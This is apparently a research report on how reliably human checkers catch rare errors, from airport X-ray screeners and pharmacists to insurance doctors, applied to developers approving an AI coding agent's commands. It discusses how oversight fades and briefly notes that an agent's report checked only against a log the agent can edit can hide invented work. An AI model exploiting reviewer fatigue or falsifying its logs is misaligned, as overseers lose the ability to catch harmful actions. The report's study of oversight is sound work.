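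Airport security looks much worse in covert tests. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. That is a catch rate of 4%, though with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly have been between 1% and 12%. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, CBS News reported in November 2017 that officers had missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives in a further round of tests.

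The covert-test failure rates of 96% in 2015 and over 70% in 2017 are for the whole checkpoint, so they don't measure how often the people at the X-ray screens missed weapons. An item can get through if any part of the checkpoint fails. The traveller may have it under their clothes, out of the baggage screener's view. The machine may not show it clearly, or the screener may send the bag for a search and the officer who opens it may find nothing. ABC News reported that in one of the 2015 tests, an investigator set off an alarm and an officer patted him down but missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

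Fairly good performance at each stage can still produce a poor overall result. If the X-ray image shows 70% of the test items clearly, screeners flag 88% of those, and the search finds 80% of the flagged items, the checkpoint stops only 49%. Covert testers can also choose hiding places that exploit the weakest stage, whereas threat image projection uses a fixed library of images. Covert tests are therefore better evidence of how a checkpoint would do against a determined attacker, and threat image projection of a screener's attention. These accounts of the two series of tests don't include how long the officers had been working, so they can't show whether attention had faded.

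### Why detection might hold in one trade and fall in the other

Airport screeners and mammogram readers differ less than they first appear to, since the screeners' hit rate also held at ordinary loads. But at high load, Meuter and Lacherez found that it fell from 94% to 87% in half an hour, about as large as the biggest fall consistent with the English data over a batch of 40 women. If d′ stayed the same, the screeners' criterion would have to rise about three times as much as the mammogram readers' falling false recalls imply theirs did.

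| | Mammogram readers in England | Airport X-ray screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Accredited specialists who read at least 5,000 cases a year and take an annual test set | Certified officers, with retraining at many airports if their hit rate is too low |
| Pace | About 36 seconds for a typical case, with no fixed limit | Under 4 seconds on average and a limit of 20 in Buser and colleagues' study |
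| Feedback | Results of further tests, and a monthly review of cancers found between screenings | Immediate for fictional threats, almost none for real ones |
| Session length | Readers choose, sometimes over two hours | Usually 20 minutes in Europe |
| Consequences of a miss | Delayed treatment for a patient | Possible deaths if the threat is real; a lower score if it is fictional |

Session length can't explain why mammogram readers' detection held while airport screeners' declined, because the mammogram readers had longer sessions. Freedom to take breaks may help, but it isn't enough, since the screeners in Buser and colleagues' longer sessions had it too and their detection still declined at high load. Feedback should favor the screeners, who get it within seconds, while mammogram readers may wait years to hear about a miss.

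Neither training nor the consequences of missing a threat can explain why, within airports, the same kind of trained screener held steady at one load and declined at another, though both may well affect how many errors people catch overall. A false query may do more harm when the queue is long, because searching a harmless bag then delays more people. By the best-criterion rule, screeners would then be right to require more evidence before querying a bag, but this should affect them as much at the start of a session as at the end.

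That leaves pace as the most likely explanation. Mammogram readers also sped up by about a quarter over a long session, but they started with over a minute per woman, so they may have been cutting time that wasn't helping them much. An airport screener who cuts one second out of four may be skipping part of the search. Buser and colleagues think screeners under a high load speed up to save mental effort, though not necessarily on purpose.

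However, screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied usually had time to look longer at each image. They handled about six or seven images a minute and spent under four seconds on each, so they were deciding for less than half of each minute. A developer answering a long run of approval prompts can usually take longer too. At five seconds each, the developer gets through 12 a minute, more than twice the rate at which Meuter and Lacherez saw detection start to fall.

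## Checking of prescriptions, alerts, trial data and claims

Pharmacists, nurses, trial monitors and insurance doctors compare an entry in a record with a rule, a patient's notes or a colleague's answer. This is more like checking an agent's commands than searching an X-ray image is. Their organisations often log the errors they catch, but rarely plant test errors, as airports do, or learn about most of the errors they miss. There is therefore much more evidence about how many errors these checkers catch than about what share they catch.

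### Pharmacists and prescriptions

In American hospitals, a pharmacist normally has to approve a doctor's order for a drug before a nurse gives it. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, the pharmacist checks the dose, route, frequency and duration against the patient's weight, kidney function, allergies and other drugs. Hospital inspectors expect a pharmacist to review nearly every order in advance, except when waiting could harm the patient. This resembles Claude Code's Manual mode, except that the reviewers are trained and checking is their main job.

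At a hospital in Jeddah, 52 pharmacists intervened 14,144 times in three months on about 155,649 orders (9.1%), according to *A Methodological Assessment of Pharmacist Therapeutic Intervention Documentation (TID)*. *Detection and correction of prescription errors by an emergency department pharmacy service* reports that pharmacists identified errors in 99 of 3,136 prescriptions (3.2%) and corrected 78 of them. They therefore corrected about 25 errors per 1,000 prescriptions, some twenty times the yield in the running example of an agent's actions. The two hospitals may have counted different things. Also, 27 of the 99 errors were incomplete prescriptions, which are probably easier to spot than a wrong dose.

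Neither figure includes errors that the pharmacists missed. Cabri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors*, used one standard procedure to record errors at 11 hospitals for six weeks, which makes the hospitals easier to compare. But they too recorded only the errors that pharmacists intercepted.

Checkers may correct fewer errors because the work they review has improved. In *Effect of Pharmacy Student Peer Supervision*, students compiled the medication records of newly admitted patients, and a pharmacist corrected the records. The pharmacist corrected an average of 0.9 errors when a peer supervised the students, compared with 1.5 without peer supervision. The most likely reason is that the records were better. But the pharmacist's time also fell, from 23 minutes to 11, and the pharmacist could have saved some of that time by checking less carefully.

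The best-known figures on volume come from a large hospital in Houston. Gorbach (2013), in *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, counted 92 staff-reported errors among the 1,887,751 orders that 50 pharmacists had verified in a year, or 4.87 per 100,000. The rate rose with the number of orders each pharmacist verified per shift (p = 0.007). The risk was highest above 400 orders a shift, according to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015), which covers the journal version of the study.

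It is harder to say how much the risk rose. Pharmacy Times gives the rates as errors per 100 shifts, but that doesn't fit well with the overall rate:

| Orders verified per shift | Published rate | Errors per 100,000 orders, if the published rate is per 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 2.58 | 13 to 26 |
| 201 to 400 | 8.44 | 21 to 42 |
| More than 400 | 11.11 | up to 28 |

Even the lightest of these shifts would have more than twice the overall rate of 4.87. The published rates make more sense as errors per 100,000 orders, because 4.87 then falls between the lowest and highest rates. If so, the risk per order was more than four times as high on the heaviest shifts as on the lightest. If the rates are per shift, the risk per order may hardly have risen, because a pharmacist who verifies three times as many orders would miss three times as many errors at the same catch rate.

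The errors also came from voluntary reports, and most misses probably went unnoticed or unreported. If 3.2% of the Houston orders contained an error, as in the emergency department, there were about 60,000 errors, and missing only 92 would mean a catch rate above 99.8%, which seems unlikely. With a catch rate of 90%, about 6,000 errors would have got through, and the reports would cover only 1.5% of them. Small differences in reporting could then look like differences in checking. For example, evening shifts had the highest rate of reported errors and night shifts the lowest, but that may be because fewer colleagues are around at night to notice a mistake.

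Pharmacists who had worked at the hospital for longer tended to have fewer reported errors, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The published summaries give only totals for the year, so they don't show whether anyone's performance changed. Tully and Buchan (2009) recorded how often pharmacists at an English hospital identified an error in a new order on 38 randomly selected days over 18 months. In China, Yang, Liao and colleagues (2019) set out to track workload and intercepted errors over three months in *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists*. Both designs measure how often pharmacists catch errors, which also changes when doctors make more or fewer mistakes.

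A further check after the pharmacist's would help separate the two. ECRI's *Pharmacotherapy Alerting System Reduces Order-Verification Errors* (2013) describes a 900-bed hospital where software examined orders that pharmacists had already verified. This check counts some of the pharmacists' misses, but only the kinds that the software's rules can detect. Without such a count over a long period, it is unknown whether pharmacists' catch rate is stable.

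### A second nurse at the bedside

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before the first nurse gives them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. They recorded whether each check was independent or primed, meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

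Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses usually complied. For 3,296 of these doses (92.5%), they carried out a primed check, in which the second nurse was told what answer to expect. Only 36 (1%) had an independent check, and the other 231 had an incomplete check or none.

The required checks had no detectable benefit. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The interval is wide partly because nurses skipped or cut short so few required checks. If the checked and unchecked doses were otherwise alike, the central estimate implies that the second nurse stopped at most about 11% of the errors that would have reached a patient, and the interval allows for up to 35%. However, nurses may have skipped checks on doses that seemed safe.

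For another 1,577 doses, the policy let the nurse decide whether to ask for a double-check, and nurses did so 26% of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower when the nurse asked for one (interval 5% to 46% lower). A nurse who chooses to ask may have a specific doubt for the colleague to check. But nurses who ask may also be more careful in general and make fewer errors even without a double-check.

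Thirty-six doses are far too few to show whether independent checks are better than primed ones, and other research doesn't fill the gap very well. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies. Only three were randomised, including one in a simulated setting. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a signed record of a double-check doesn't mean the second nurse checked independently. Interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of an available colleague and a belief that the check is unnecessary all hinder double-checking. Social loafing could also hinder it.

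An approval prompt is also a primed check, because the agent presents its command as the next step. For an independent check, the developer would have to decide which branches to delete before seeing the agent's list. That would be tedious for every command but might be practical for a sample, or for a few commands that can't be undone.

Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Westbrook and colleagues don't report whether the second nurse's contribution changed during a shift or over the months.

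### Alerts that clinicians override

Medical software also alerts clinicians, for example when two drugs interact badly or a patient is due for a vaccine. Clinicians can accept or override each alert. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review which found that they override between 49% and 96% of alerts. Their position is similar to that of someone reviewing an agent's flagged actions when most of the flags are false alarms.

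Ancker and colleagues wanted to know whether clinicians override alerts because they are overloaded or because they have seen the same alert so often that they no longer notice it. They examined three and a half years of alerts to 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, including about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

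Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no more likely to override reminders, but each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). Some alerts were repeats, which the same clinician had already received that year for the same patient. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate.

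Careful clinicians could produce much the same pattern, although it looks like fatigue. Suppose a typical visit brings 3.2 reminders, the median in the data, and a clinician accepts the one that is useful. If the software adds another reminder that is never useful, a clinician who reads just as carefully as before still accepts one, but the acceptance rate falls from 31% to 24%. That relative drop of about 24% is well within the interval.

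Overriding may also cause the repeats, rather than repeats causing clinicians to override. If a reminder about an overdue test comes back at the next visit because nobody ordered the test, clinicians who override more reminders will receive more reminders and more repeats. Ancker and colleagues can't rule this out, because they compared clinicians with one another and didn't randomly vary how many alerts each received.

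What clinicians did with the repeats gives some idea of whether they were still discriminating:

| | Repeats overridden after accepting the first alert | Repeats overridden after overriding the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 51.9% | 87.9% |
| Drug alerts | 58.4% | 99.9% |

Clinicians' first decision on an alert made a large difference to how they handled repeats of it, so they were not dismissing every repeat by reflex. They may have remembered that the patient had refused the vaccine or had taken both drugs safely for years. But part of the difference could come from variation between clinicians, since those who accept most alerts will tend to accept both the first and the repeat.

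Ancker and colleagues couldn't review the more than one million alerts by hand, so they don't show whether the overrides were right. They note that many overrides are appropriate because the clinician has information that the software lacks. Like the approval rate for agent prompts, an override rate can be high whether the people checking are careful or careless.

Their background section mentions a smaller study in which experts judged overrides of warnings about warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is more worrying than a low acceptance rate, because it suggests that poor alerts made people miss good ones. In a randomised trial of public health messages, each additional message per week lowered people's odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. So higher volume probably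 reduces attention somewhat, though remembering a message isn't the same as acting on it correctly.

Removing poor alerts seems to help, but the usual measure, the share of alerts overridden, can exaggerate the improvement. At one hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. Retiring half of all alerts would have produced the same drop if pharmacists had always overridden those alerts and treated the rest as before.

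Some clinicians ignore alerts without feeling tired of them. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the alerts in their system weren't effective, so they didn't rely on them and felt no fatigue. Others described quickly dismissing an alert that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. Not relying on alerts may be a sensible response to a bad system, but it would also lead the person to miss the occasional important warning.

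Ancker and colleagues also tracked how often clinicians accepted six reminders introduced during the study. If familiarity dulls people's response, acceptance should start high and then fall. Only a flu vaccine reminder followed this pattern, and its decline could also be explained by patients getting the vaccine elsewhere, as many probably had by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, and the other three showed no clear pattern. With only 46 clinicians and six reminders, the analysis could easily have missed a modest decline.

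In an earlier randomised study by Embi and Leonard, doctors' response to alerts about patients who might suit a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But missing a recruit harms nobody directly, and doctors may have learned which patients were unlikely to qualify. The evidence on whether acceptance falls over months is therefore mixed, and neither study tracked the share of worthwhile alerts that people acted on. The results fit the idea that people reasonably dismiss alerts at least as well as they fit fatigue, though the warfarin study is the best reason to think that attention suffers too.

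### Comparing trial data with patients' records

In a clinical trial, hospital staff copy information from patients' records into electronic forms. In source data verification, a monitor from the company or institution running the trial compares the forms with the original records. For a long time, many companies had monitors check most or all of the data. This checking accounts for an estimated 25% to 40% of a trial's cost, according to *Source Data Verification (SDV) Quality in Clinical Research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024).

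In *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (2014), Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues measured how much source data verification changed the data in 1,168 completed trials. About 3.7% of the values entered by staff were later changed for any reason. Automated checks prompted corrections to 1.4% of values, and source data verification prompted corrections to 1.1% in the median trial. The rate for source data verification was highest in cancer trials, at 2.7%.

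Sheetz and colleagues inferred from timing which corrections were due to the monitor. They counted changes that staff made while a monitor's query was open, and changes within a set period after a visit if nobody else had raised a query. Staff might have made some of those changes anyway. The researchers worked for drug companies, or for a firm that sells trial software, and wrote for an industry group that already favoured less verification. They had reason to emphasise how little verification changed the data, although they published the figures for each medical field.

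Later checks found even fewer errors. In *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, monitors rechecked 340,532 values from a completed part of a trial and found errors in 1,234 (0.36%). The error rate was 1.3% in patients' health histories and 0.4% in the daily records.

A low correction rate matters less if the few errors are important, and the most important ones may be omissions. Sheetz and colleagues found that staff first recorded 7.5% of adverse events (medical problems during the trial) within a day of a monitor's visit, and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Delays, such as waiting for laboratory results, could explain some of these late entries. Still, a monitor who reads the patient's notes can find an event missing from the form, which software that checks only the form may miss.

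*Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* also found weaknesses in the reporting of serious adverse events. Monitors spent 594 days visiting hospitals and raised 3,253 queries, or five to six a day. Quality control of 7,686 key values found 36 errors, 30 of them concerning serious adverse events.

Most corrections don't seem to change a trial's conclusions. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) analysed one trial with and without complete verification. According to Sheetz and colleagues, most of the errors were random copying mistakes that didn't favour either treatment. Correcting them changed one secondary analysis but not the main findings. Complete verification also missed four patients who weren't eligible for the trial.

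Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials*, rechecked patients' data from three large trials after the databases had closed. Hamidi and colleagues list this paper among the studies that found no important effect on results. They also describe an observational study in which uncorrected errors would have affected the results, but that study's data had undergone few earlier checks.

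The share of errors that trial monitors catch is unknown. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles about the quality of source data verification and found none that measured this share against an independent count of errors. One article used complete verification as the standard for correct data, although it acknowledged that errors remained after verification. It is also unknown whether the catch rate is stable over a day of reading records or over the years of a trial.

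Some trials have since moved to risk-based monitoring, which often means checking only the most important data, or a sample, and using central analysis to find hospitals with unusual results. Hamidi and colleagues summarise a 2021 Cochrane review of eight studies that compared ways of monitoring trials. The review concluded with moderate certainty that risk-based monitoring was no worse than extensive visits, judged by the critical and major problems found.

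Hamidi and colleagues suggest that complete verification may miss so many errors that doing less of it makes little difference. Suppose 1.5% of values are wrong. If monitors catch 90% of the errors they review, complete verification leaves 0.15% of values wrong, while checking a random fifth leaves 1.23%. If they catch only 40%, the figures are 0.9% and 1.38%. Sampling therefore adds 1.08 percentage points to the error rate in the first case, but only 0.48 in the second.

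Another possibility is that other checks find the same problems. In one trial that Sheetz and colleagues cite, researchers judged afterwards that central monitoring could have identified 95% of what monitors found on site. If so, only 5% of those findings required a visit. Central analysis can also find invented data that a visit would miss because someone made up both the patient's record and the form, so the two agree. A checker who compares an agent's report only with a log that the agent can edit has the same problem.

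### Insurance claims denied in batches

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed off on automated denials in batches. An algorithm checked whether Cigna considered each test or procedure acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the system put the claim forward for denial. Former employees said the doctors didn't see the patients' files.

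Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that its doctors didn't reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. The company declined to answer further questions about the process and didn't respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

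For these doctors, an error would be a denial that they should have stopped. ProPublica describes one in which Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had confirmed that the patient was deficient, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer who read the patient's medical record overturned the decision seven months after the test.

One reversed denial isn't enough to calculate a catch rate. The report doesn't give the number of proposed denials that were wrong, or the number that doctors refused to sign. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would reveal only some of the errors. At that rate, 285,000 out of 300,000 denials would never be reviewed again.

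If the doctors couldn't see the file, they couldn't have found an error that depended on it, however long they looked, so the 1.2 seconds isn't evidence of fading attention either. The arrangement also made financial sense for the company. Former executives said that processing a denial individually could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, while a wrong denial left the patient with the bill.

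The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members later sued the company, claiming it had broken California's rules on thorough and fair review. The published documents give the speed and volume of denials but not the number of errors the doctors caught, so the catch rate is unknown, as is whether it was stable.

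## Trials of ways to raise the catch rate

A team can use planted errors to test whether a remedy helps its checkers catch more errors. These planted errors can also raise the catch rate themselves, by making errors seem more common.

### How many planted errors a team needs

Suppose a team suspects that its catch rate has fallen from p₁ in one period to p₂ in the next. To have an 80% chance of confirming the fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level, it needs about

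n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

planted errors in each period, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. Anthropic's testers went from catching 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to 5% later on. For a fall of that size, n is 106. In general, the fewer percentage points the catch rate falls by, the more planted errors the team needs:

| Fall in catch rate | Errors needed in each period | Actions containing that many natural errors, at 0.2% prevalence |
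|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 42 | 21,000 |
| 17% to 5% | 106 | 53,000 |
| 60% to 50% | 388 | 194,000 |
| 85% to 80% | 906 | 453,000 |

Natural errors are too rare for such a trial. Reading 53,000 actions at five seconds each takes about 74 hours, and the team needs two such periods. Someone would then have to recheck the same actions more carefully to find the errors. If the team plants one error per 100 actions, it collects 106 errors in about 15 hours of reading.

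The formula treats each planted error as a separate test, so a team would learn much less from a hundred copies of the same bad command than from a hundred different ones. The errors also have to be equally hard to catch in both periods. If a team pools the results of ten checkers, each checker needs only about 11 planted errors per period. The pooled results would show whether the team's overall catch rate had fallen, but not which members were catching less.

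Planting errors also changes the catch rate the team is trying to measure. The checker in the running example catches 60% of the 20 errors in 10,000 actions and queries 1% of the sound actions. Adding 100 planted errors makes errors six times as common relative to sound actions. If the checker adjusts perfectly and d′ stays the same, the best-criterion rule gives a false query rate of 5.1% and a catch rate of 83%, compared with 60% without planted errors. Planting one error per 1,000 actions distorts the catch rate less, raising it to 66%, but collecting 106 errors then takes 106,000 actions.

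With the heavier planting, the checker would catch between four and five more of the 20 real errors but raise about 410 more false queries. That is roughly 90 false queries for each extra catch, so the heavier planting is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 90 times as much harm as a false query. The checker also has to read the 100 planted commands, which must be harmless if approved.

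### Bursts of frequent targets

In their 2007 luggage experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find more rare targets. These included having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017). Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, raised detection of rare targets.

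*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback. Among these, the experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, with a target in half the bags, and told people after each of these bags whether they had been right. People then missed no larger share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. But false alarms also rose and sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts had only made people more willing to report a target. The bursts also added 400 bags to a search for 20 rare targets.

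In two later studies, one with baggage screeners and one with specialists who examine cervical cells, bursts both raised d′ and lowered the criterion. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts raise d′ only in tasks where rarity had lowered it. They also note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen items. While it lasts, people seem to judge how common targets are from the bursts, as Caruso and colleagues argue.

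Adding frequent targets may not help people find a rare target of a different kind. In one of the 2007 experiments, a water bottle appeared in 44% of the bags, and people were no better at finding a gun that appeared in 1%. When people were looking for tools in general, however, a frequent tool did help them find a rare one.

### Spreading the planted targets out

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets work as well when they are scattered through the task as when they are grouped together. In the first of four experiments, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. In some sessions, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either as one block in the middle or spread throughout. Both arrangements raised detection by about the same amount.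 Scattering the targets seems more practical for a working team, because the team can then track its catch rate over the whole session.

In the next experiment, people looked for two targets, a T and an O. The more often the planted displays contained a target, the more people improved at finding it. When all 50 contained a T, people got no better at finding an O. A team that plants only deletions of the wrong files might therefore not make its checkers any better at noticing an uploaded password.

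In the third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 people, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked first at letters that resembled the target they had seen most often in the planted displays, but they didn't look at significantly more of the 24 letters before giving up. The share of targets that people missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for most of the gain.

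A fourth experiment with 81 people found a similar rise, from 68.7% to 74.4%, and tested whether feedback was necessary. Without feedback, people still improved at finding the frequently planted target, but not the target that made up a fifth of the planted displays. With feedback, they improved somewhat at both. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, particularly after a miss, because a planted target that somebody overlooks can't change their idea of how common targets are.

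Becker and colleagues think the planted targets improved discriminability, since false alarms didn't rise. That is uncertain, because false alarms were too rare to calculate d′. Someone with a detection rate of 68.7% and a false alarm rate of 1% could reach 74.4% detection just by becoming readier to report a target, and their false alarm rate would rise only to about 1.5%, a difference that is easy to miss. The eye movements are better evidence of a real improvement, but that improvement depends on the planted targets looking like the real ones. It is unclear what the equivalent of looking alike would be for commands, since the same few words can be harmless in one project and disastrous in another.

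The gain also took a lot of extra time. In the fourth experiment, people searched 50 planted displays alongside 150 real ones. They spent about two seconds answering each planted display and three taking in the feedback, which made the task more than half as long again. They also took about 5% longer on real displays without a target. With the planted displays, they found fewer than two more of the 30 real targets.

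Airports that adopted threat image projection reportedly detected more threats than airports that hadn't. This fits these results, though the airports may have differed in other ways.

### Planted cases or a second reader

Time spent on planted errors could instead go to a second check. Chen and Howe compared the two in a simulation of breast screening in Australia, where two people read each mammogram, as in England. In the version with planted errors, only one person looked at each real image, and the time saved went to inserted images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The researchers told participants about the inserted images in advance and gave feedback on them, since a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

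In the first experiment, people looked for a faint T on a noisy background. The inserted cases probably raised both detection and false alarms. Chen and Howe put the odds at about 11 to 1 that the criterion was lower than with double screening, but at only about 3 to 1 that d′ was higher. A second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Detection and false alarms both rose again, and d′ was about the same under both procedures. Chen and Howe had hoped to arrange a clinical trial, but concluded that they couldn't recommend one.

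Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial searchers, so a modest advantage for either procedure could have gone unnoticed. The workloads also weren't quite equal. In the first experiment, people working with inserted cases took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double screening. Allowing for the larger share of images with targets, the average image took about a fifth longer with inserted cases.

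A second reader checking an agent's actions can also notice kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Planted errors add to the reviewer's load, which matters if reviewers tire as the simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes.

### When a majority vote makes misses worse

However, whether adding checkers raises the catch rate depends on how the team combines their answers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

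The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose each of three people independently catches a given error with probability p. All three catch it with probability p³, and exactly two do with probability 3p²(1 − p), so a majority catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The vote does worse than one person when this is less than p. Dividing by p and rearranging gives (2p − 1)(p − 1) > 0, which is true for any p between 0 and ½. If each person is more likely than not to miss the error, most of the group will probably miss it, and a larger group only makes that more certain:

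| Each checker catches | Majority of three catches | Majority of seven catches | At least one of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did | 5% | 0.8% | 36% |
| 30% | 22% | 13% | 66% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 94% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

Even so, voting can improve discriminability (d′). If each person catches 48.9% of errors and queries 3% of sound items, d′ is about 1.85. A majority vote of three people catches slightly fewer errors, 48.4%, but queries only 0.3% of sound items, which raises d′ to about 2.75. The vote removes many individual mistakes, but it also requires two people to object before an action is stopped. If one objection is enough, the same three people catch 87% of errors and query 8.7% of sound items. These figures assume that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, but people who all expect errors to be rare will tend to miss the same ones. Either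 rule takes three times as much checking time as a single checker.

### Changing what checkers get feedback on

Many companies that pay people to label images mix in items with known answers, to train and score the labellers. Epping and colleagues tested whether the mix of these items affects how people judge the rest. In a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a medical labelling platform, 290 people classified blood cells in contests for small cash prizes. A third of the cells had known answers and came with feedback. The share of cancerous cells among these was 20% for some people and 50% for others. Among the remaining cells, it was 20% for everyone.

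Among the cells they got no feedback on, people given the balanced feedback missed fewer cancerous ones but raised more false alarms. People who got the 20% feedback had missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. The balanced feedback made the two error rates much more equal, as a lower criterion would.

The number of false alarms that such a shift adds for each extra catch depends heavily on prevalence. If a checker who misses 37.5% of errors and queries 12.5% of sound items shifts until the two rates are equal, with d′ unchanged, both will be about 23%. Among 1,000 cells of which 200 are cancerous, that means 29 more catches and 85 more false alarms, or about three false alarms for each extra catch. Among 10,000 agent actions with 20 errors, it means about three more catches and over 1,000 more false alarms.

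A team that already plants errors can easily change the mix of cases it uses for feedback. But if it uses the same planted errors to estimate its ordinary catch rate, the estimate will be too high. Epping and colleagues therefore recommend one set for feedback, with as many errors as the team thinks useful, and a separate set for measurement, with errors as frequent as in real work.

They also tried asking people how likely each cell was to be cancerous instead of asking for a yes or no. The researchers used the items with known answers to correct each person's probabilities:

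ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Here p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. A positive β raises every estimate, while α makes the estimates more or less extreme. With the 20% feedback, averages of nine corrected answers were systematically too low. For example, when the average was between about 29% and 43%, roughly three-quarters of the cells were cancerous. The researchers therefore corrected the averages in the same way. The group then missed about 9% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no answers. False alarms rose, but only to about 3%.

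A stated probability gives more information than a yes or no, so part of this gain may come from telling bad items from good ones more accurately. The correction itself mostly changes how much doubt it takes to trigger a query. When the researchers applied it only to individuals, misses rose to about 60% and false alarms fell to about 3%. The full method also needs nine people per item, which would be far too many for routine approval prompts but might suit a few irreversible commands.

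### Rewards, pledges and bad news

Paying people more for catching errors should lower their criterion, because they forgo more money with each miss. If the checker in the running example saw a miss as twice as bad as before, the catch rate should rise from 60% to 70% and the false query rate from 1% to 2%. That is two more catches and about 100 more false queries in 10,000 actions.

In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people had limited time to look for three targets that differed in rarity. When the rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all three earned the same. The faster responses suggest that people looked for the valuable targets first, though they may also have been more willing to report them. Rarity still affected performance more than reward did. An earlier experiment restored detection of rare targets by paying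 more for them, but two others contradict that result.

A company can pay checkers a bonus only for the catches it knows about, so the bonus depends on planted errors or later audits. The company also needs to penalize checkers for querying correct actions, since otherwise they would earn the most by rejecting everything.

Telling people they are doing badly is cheaper and has a similar effect. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), 60 people without medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block, some participants read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. These figures were invented. These participants missed fewer cancers than those who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and d′ didn't change significantly.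 False praise made no difference.

Kunar and colleagues then tried false feedback on both kinds of error, hoping to reduce both. Misses didn't fall, and false alarms rose. In an earlier experiment by Schwark and colleagues, false reports of missed targets increased detections but also false alarms. A company that lied to its checkers would probably lose their trust once they found out. Telling them accurately how many planted errors they missed may be alarming enough to make lying unnecessary.

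Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a search for letters but not in a search for cancers. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers. Kunar and colleagues think a cancer search already motivates people, which could explain why the pledge didn't help there. Fewer misses could mean that people saw more or that they became more willing to report what they saw. Both measures take very little time, but a reminder that works at first may lose its effect after months of approving commands.

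### Choosing better checkers

People differ greatly in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment in which three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students to see whether short tests could identify good searchers in advance. The students looked for a T that appeared in 10% of displays, and their average score (hits minus false alarms) was 40%.

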